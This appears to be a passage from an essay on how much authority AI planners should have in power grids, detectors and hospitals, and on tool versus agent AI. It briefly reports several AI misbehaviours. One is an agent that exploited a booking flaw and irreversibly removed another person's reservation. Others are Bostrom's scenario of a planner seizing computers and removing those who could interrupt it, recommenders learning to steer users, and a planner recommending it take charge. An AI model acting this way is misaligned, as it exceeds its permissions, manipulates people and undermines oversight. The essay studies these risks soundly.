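| Approval of a plan | Nothing happens before approval, but afterwards the steps run | The decider can recognise danger (conditions may change after approval) |
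| Execution unless vetoed | The action goes ahead | Nothing takes effect except through the decider |
| Free action within pre-approved limits | The planner carries on as normal | A person has the time and authority to refuse each action |
| Automatic intervention if nobody acts in time | The machine acts at the last moment | Nothing takes effect except through the decider, but only once the decider has missed the deadline |

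Under pre-approved limits, the program that enforces the limits takes the final decision. People did their deciding earlier, when they wrote the limits.

Although a veto and an automatic intervention look alike on a screen with a countdown, a veto applies to anything the planner proposes, urgent or not, while an intervention happens only if the danger remains at the last moment. With the F-16's ground-collision system, for example, a pilot who has already solved the problem another way will not trigger an intervention. Automatic intervention also reduces reliance on the assumption that doing nothing is safe, which most often fails in emergencies. But the software must distinguish "no" from silence, or it will overrule an operator who considered the action and rejected it.

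### One overload, two remedies

Suppose again that a line will disconnect 15 minutes after an alarm. The planner has found two remedies. One is a switching action that takes 4 minutes and can be reversed by operators. The other is cutting power to a glassworks, which takes 1 minute and ruins a furnace as it cools. The last time to decide is therefore minute 11 for the switching action and minute 14 for the glassworks.

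| Arrangement | Switching | Cutting off the glassworks |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | If the operator is away, the line is lost | If the operator is away, the line is lost but the furnace survives |
| Approval of a plan | Starts at once if the operator approved this response in the morning | Happens only if the operator accepted the damage in advance |
| Execution unless vetoed | Starts after the countdown | An absent operator loses the furnace, even if switching would have been enough |
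| Free action within limits | Starts within seconds | Lies outside the limits, so the planner has to ask |
| Automatic intervention | Starts at a set minute if nobody has answered | Happens at minute 14 if the line is still overloaded |

Automatic switching has to start by minute 8 if cutting off the glassworks is to remain a last resort. This assumes that the operator needs 2 minutes to see whether the switching worked and decide about the glassworks, and that cutting it off takes 1 minute. The switching itself takes 4 minutes, so starting at minute 11, the obvious time, would leave no time for these steps before the line disconnects at minute 15.

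I would let the planner do the switching by itself, within limits that a program checks, and require a person's approval for the glassworks. Approving the whole response in the morning would also save time, but the software would then have to check the plan again before each step, because a repair crew may have started work on one of the lines since the approval.

### A rule for choosing

The right arrangement depends on how much time is available, whether someone can undo a mistake, and whether engineers can specify the danger well enough for a program to test for it.

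Being able to undo an action is not enough by itself. It has to happen before the harm becomes permanent:

time to notice the mistake + time to undo it < time until lasting harm

Even a switching action can fail this test. It is irreversible in practice if it will disconnect a second line after 3 minutes but an operator needs 1 minute to notice the mistake and 4 more to reverse it.

People and software both misjudge whether an action can be undone. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, recount an Australian news story about a user who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked an AI agent whether it could improve their place. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the person at the front of the list. The user immediately told it to reverse the change, but it could not restore the reservation. Trying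 an action in a simulator first avoids some of these mistakes. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes Grid-Agent, which tests its fixes for grid faults in an isolated environment and can roll them back before accepting them.

Reversibility also affects what silence should mean. Letting an action go ahead without an answer is better than doing nothing if

chance that the action is dangerous × harm it would do < loss if nobody acts

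In the earlier illustrative example, 1% of proposals are dangerous and a dangerous one does 100 units of harm, so acting without a reply does 1 unit of harm on average. The planner should therefore treat silence as approval in an emergency where inaction would do 50 units of harm, but not on a healthy grid where acting would prevent only half a unit. An irreversible mistake might do 10,000 units of harm. Acting without a reply would then do 100 units of harm on average, so the planner should wait for an answer even in the emergency.

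Danger is relatively easy to specify for a power grid. *Assured autonomy* (2025) notes that operators already work under explicit conditions: supply must equal demand, flows and voltages must stay within limits, and the grid must survive credible faults. A program can test all of these, but it can't account for a repair crew unless someone has entered the crew's location.

Together these considerations give a rough rule:

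| Can a person judge it in time? | Can someone undo a mistake in time? | Can a program test for the danger? | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Free action within limits |
| Yes | Yes | No | Approval of a plan, or a veto if waiting is costly |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | Approval of each action, plus a software check where possible |
| No | Yes or no | Yes | Free action within limits for frequent corrections, automatic intervention for rare emergencies |
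| No | Yes | No | Automatic intervention, if inaction would probably do more harm |
| No | No | No | A fallback prepared in advance, without the planner |

The last row requires the prepared answer even though the planner's might be better, because nobody could check the planner's answer or undo it. The operator would be relying entirely on the planner's record in situations it has rarely encountered.

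### A particle detector and two kinds of drip

The assistant planned for CERN's ALICE-FIT particle detector is a cautious version of partial authority. It will start by giving advice and may later propose commands for an operator to confirm. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* specifies that each command will be a separate procedure with bounded settings, which developers can test separately, and that only staff with the right permissions will be able to trigger it. The design therefore combines approval of each action with pre-approved limits. If the operator does not respond, the command does not run, and the likely result is lost physics data, because the experiment cannot record any without this detector. Accepting that loss for the sake of caution is reasonable when no lives depend on a quick response.

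*A-CPES* (2026), a framework for AI agents in energy systems, raises the question of what evidence would justify giving an AI more autonomy. In its proposal, the CERN team writes only that the system will issue commands as it matures. The team's planned measurements include how many suggestions operators mark as correct, how long diagnosis takes and how often operators intervene by hand. The team hopes for fewer interventions, but the number would also fall if operators failed to intervene when they should.

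Granting authority one command at a time at least lets the team collect evidence for each command separately. To be 95% confident that a command goes wrong less than once in 1,000 uses, the team would need about 3,000 uses without an error. A command used twice a week would take 29 years to reach that number. Experience alone can therefore justify more authority only for commonly used commands, and the others would need thousands of tests in a laboratory or simulator.

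Hospitals have a more developed range of arrangements. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) describes blood-pressure control systems that range from those that give advice, to those that wait for a clinician to confirm, to those that act alone but allow an emergency override. Requiring confirmation reduces some of the risks of automation but can bring back delay and extra work.

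The delay from confirming a dose matters more when the sensor is faster. With an inflatable cuff, an automatic system takes 2 to 4 minutes from a change in pressure to an effect on the patient. With a sensor inside an artery, it can take 10 to 30 seconds. Clinicians who adjust the drug by hand typically take more than two minutes to respond. If confirming a dose took two minutes, the whole process would take 1.5 to 2 times as long with the cuff but 5 to 13 times as long with the arterial sensor, so faster sensors strengthen the case for automatic control.

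A controller should have less authority when its signal deteriorates. In one early system, monitoring failures, mostly caused by shivering, interrupted automatic control in 7 of 60 patients. Felippe and colleagues want controllers to switch to more conservative modes when their data are too poor or arrive too late. I think a grid planner should likewise lose authority when its meters disagree.

The automatic systems for intravenous fluids also have less authority than the word "automatic" suggests. In all ten systems that Avital and colleagues reviewed, a clinician set the treatment target, and the machine at most decided how to reach it.

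### The case for tool AI

People have had the same argument about AI in general, including future systems more capable than any person. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a well-known case for AI that advises rather than decides. He made it in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

Karnofsky's model for a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. In Karnofsky's terms, an agent calculates which action would maximise some quantity and then executes it, while a tool does the same calculation and explains the result to a person. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the execution. Such a tool would have no goal of its own and so no reason to trick anyone, and people could use it to examine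 a goal before building an agent to pursue it.

Karnofsky thought people could eventually stop reviewing some of a tool's work. If a tool needed more data, for example, they could stop checking particular steps of its data collection once those steps had proved reliable. This is close to letting the tool act freely within limits.

In the comments on the post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, the institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a safe tool would not be much easier to design than a safe agent, though he did not deny some difference in safety. Another commenter pointed out that people can easily follow driving directions safely, but might carry out a large and complicated plan without understanding its purpose.

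Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) covers both tools and *oracles*, which are AIs that only answer questions. Bostrom accepts that an oracle is easier to contain and that people can check some of its answers with little effort. But its answers could manipulate people, and whoever controlled it could gain enormous power. Bostrom worries that a tool's search for a plan, if powerful enough, might find that the best plan starts with acquiring more computers and getting rid of anyone who could interrupt. He argues that if such behaviour can arise unplanned, it would be better to build an agent openly, so that programmers can see more easily what determines its output.

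This worry applies to a grid planner only if the planner can act on the outside world during its search. One confined to a simulator might find a terrible plan, but someone would still have to approve it. The approver would need to recognise the danger, so the commenter's objection applies again. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan may use the AI itself. A planner asked for the cheapest way to run a grid could recommend putting itself in charge, and that might be the cheapest option.

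### Will systems that act displace systems that advise?

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that advice-only AI cannot last, for two reasons. Agents are worth more because they don't have to wait for people, and they become more intelligent because they learn by acting.

The economic argument is based on Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. In the grid emergency, suppose the planner takes 20 minutes, the operator's review 5 and the switching 4. Removing the review would cut the total from 29 minutes to 24, making the process 1.2 times as fast. If a better planner takes one second, the same 5-minute review takes up more than half of the total, and removing it would cut the total from about 9 minutes to 4, making the process 2.2 times as fast.

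This part of the argument seems right wherever speed is valuable. It explains why the pressure is so strong in blood-pressure control and in high-frequency trading, which is Gwern's example. The argument is much weaker for day-ahead switching plans, because a ten-minute review delays nothing if nobody will use the plan until the next day. But Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect that GridOptions, the Dutch advisory tool, will need to cover real-time operation as well as planning, and the delay would matter there.

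Gwern adds that people eventually stop improving the AI's results. In "advanced chess", where players use computers, people helped by choosing among the computer's suggestions until about 2007, when their mistakes began to decide more games. That fits the finding that a reviewer helps only over a limited range of AI ability. Grid operators may stay useful for longer than chess players did, because they can know things the planner doesn't, such as the status of repair crews.

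The argument from intelligence starts from the fact that an agent can choose only to give advice. The best agent must therefore be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Agents can also try things and learn from the results. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, began by predicting human moves and became superhuman only by playing against itself.

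Most of this learning doesn't require authority over a real system. AlphaGo learned by playing against a copy of itself, and many of Gwern's other examples concern choices inside the computer, such as which data to train on. The AlphaZero-based planner in the grid demonstration described earlier learned in a simulated grid and then offered suggestions to an operator. A planner can therefore act millions of times in training and only advise once deployed. It learns less when the simulator is a poor copy of the real system, but recording what happens after operators follow its advice would supply some of the missing data.

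In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes another alternative to a single powerful agent: providing advanced AI as a range of services. According to Gwern's summary, Drexler expects narrow tools to win economically despite the advantages of agents. For general-purpose AI, events have favoured Gwern's view over Drexler's. Lu and Bengio describe a move from chatbots to agents that receive a goal and work out how to achieve it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, says labs are interested in agents because they make business sense and users want them.

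I find Gwern's remarks about recommendations more worrying than the forecast. YouTube changed its recommender from predicting what people would watch next to learning from the later effects of its recommendations. One of its developers called this the largest improvement from a single launch in two years and said it could lead users "toward a different state", although the program still only made recommendations. Gwern suspects that even Google Maps is partly an agent, because Google presumably tests changes on users to increase their use of it. A planner that only gives advice can learn to steer its operators in the same way if its training rewards what happens after they read the advice.

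### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to remove that incentive. In 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. The proposal divides agency into intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. Karnofsky's tool cannot execute its plans, while a Scientist AI would have no goals and very limited ability to affect the world.

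The important difference is how the system is trained. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require that training never reward a prediction for its effects after release, which rules out the YouTube method. They would also record most text as a claim that someone made, so that the system learns to explain what people say instead of imitating it. They specify what this conversion must achieve but have not yet given a complete algorithm.

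They prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that score about equally well in training, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Nobody has measured either number for a real system. The paper argues that both should be small, because causing a difficult kind of harm takes many coordinated errors, which training does not reward.

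The bound covers predictors that would cause harm through hidden goals. It does not cover mistakes from missing data, deliberate misuse, or the safety of any agent that someone builds around the predictor. Such an agent could be easy to build, because a program could repeatedly query the predictor for what an agent would do next and then do it.

Bengio and colleagues expect people to build agents anyway, so they propose also using the predictor as a guard. It would estimate the harm from each proposed action and block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold. The 2026 version compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it abstains, which partly addresses the danger of inaction. Suppose a switching action carries a 2% chance of a blackout. On a healthy grid, where doing nothing carries a 0.1% chance, the action raises the odds of a blackout about 20-fold, and the guard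 would probably block it. If doing nothing carries a 40% chance, the same action is much safer than abstaining, and the guard would allow it.

A guard of this kind has to make the decision rather than add more advice. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an agent handling an appeal over a video that queried a risk predictor about its next step and got back a risk of zero. The agent took this to mean it had met all the procedural conditions, and went ahead with its original action. Lu and Bengio would combine the predictor with conventional checks. The surrounding software could then allow an action, add restrictions, request a new plan, refer the action to a person or start a fallback. If it works, Scientist AI would therefore make partial authority safer, but it wouldn't limit AI to giving advice.

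### What could hold the limit in place

Regulation has the best record so far of keeping these systems advisory. Of the ten fluid systems that Avital and colleagues reviewed in 2022, only two were known to have FDA approval, and both were advisory. One was Acumen AFM, which used to be automatic. The other was Burn Navigator, which advises on fluids for burns. Its developers had built an automatic version for research and animal testing but had not brought it to market. A team at the University of Maryland also planned to turn one of its automatic systems into an advisory one. All three cases are the opposite of what Gwern forecast.

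Regulators can also change their minds when the evidence improves. The FDA had already approved a partly automatic system for delivering insulin. Regulation seems able to delay giving a system authority until someone has tested it, which may be enough for a safety argument.

Liability may also help keep the limit in place. A manufacturer that sells only advice can say that the hospital made the decision, so the manufacturer has a reason to keep the "accept" button even if nobody has time to think before pressing it.

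Customers mostly push to give AI planners more authority. Google's operators asked for savings without the manual work, and many Claude Code users switched off its approval prompts. One system administrator in the 2012 discussion said that moving from a program that answers questions to one that takes action was a natural progression once the answers had proved reliable, but that learning to do this safely had taken long experience and many errors. Pilots' associations, however, want AI to offer options and leave the choice to the pilot.

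Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to continue. It should be weaker for power grids than for most businesses, because a transmission company usually has no local rival that could take its customers by switching faster. The company can therefore take a few minutes for review if its regulator lets it recover the cost.

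AI developers and armed forces have rivals, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous AI. It argues that only global coordination can solve this problem, and suggests that coordination would be easier if a safer kind of AI offered many of the same benefits, because everyone would have less to give up.
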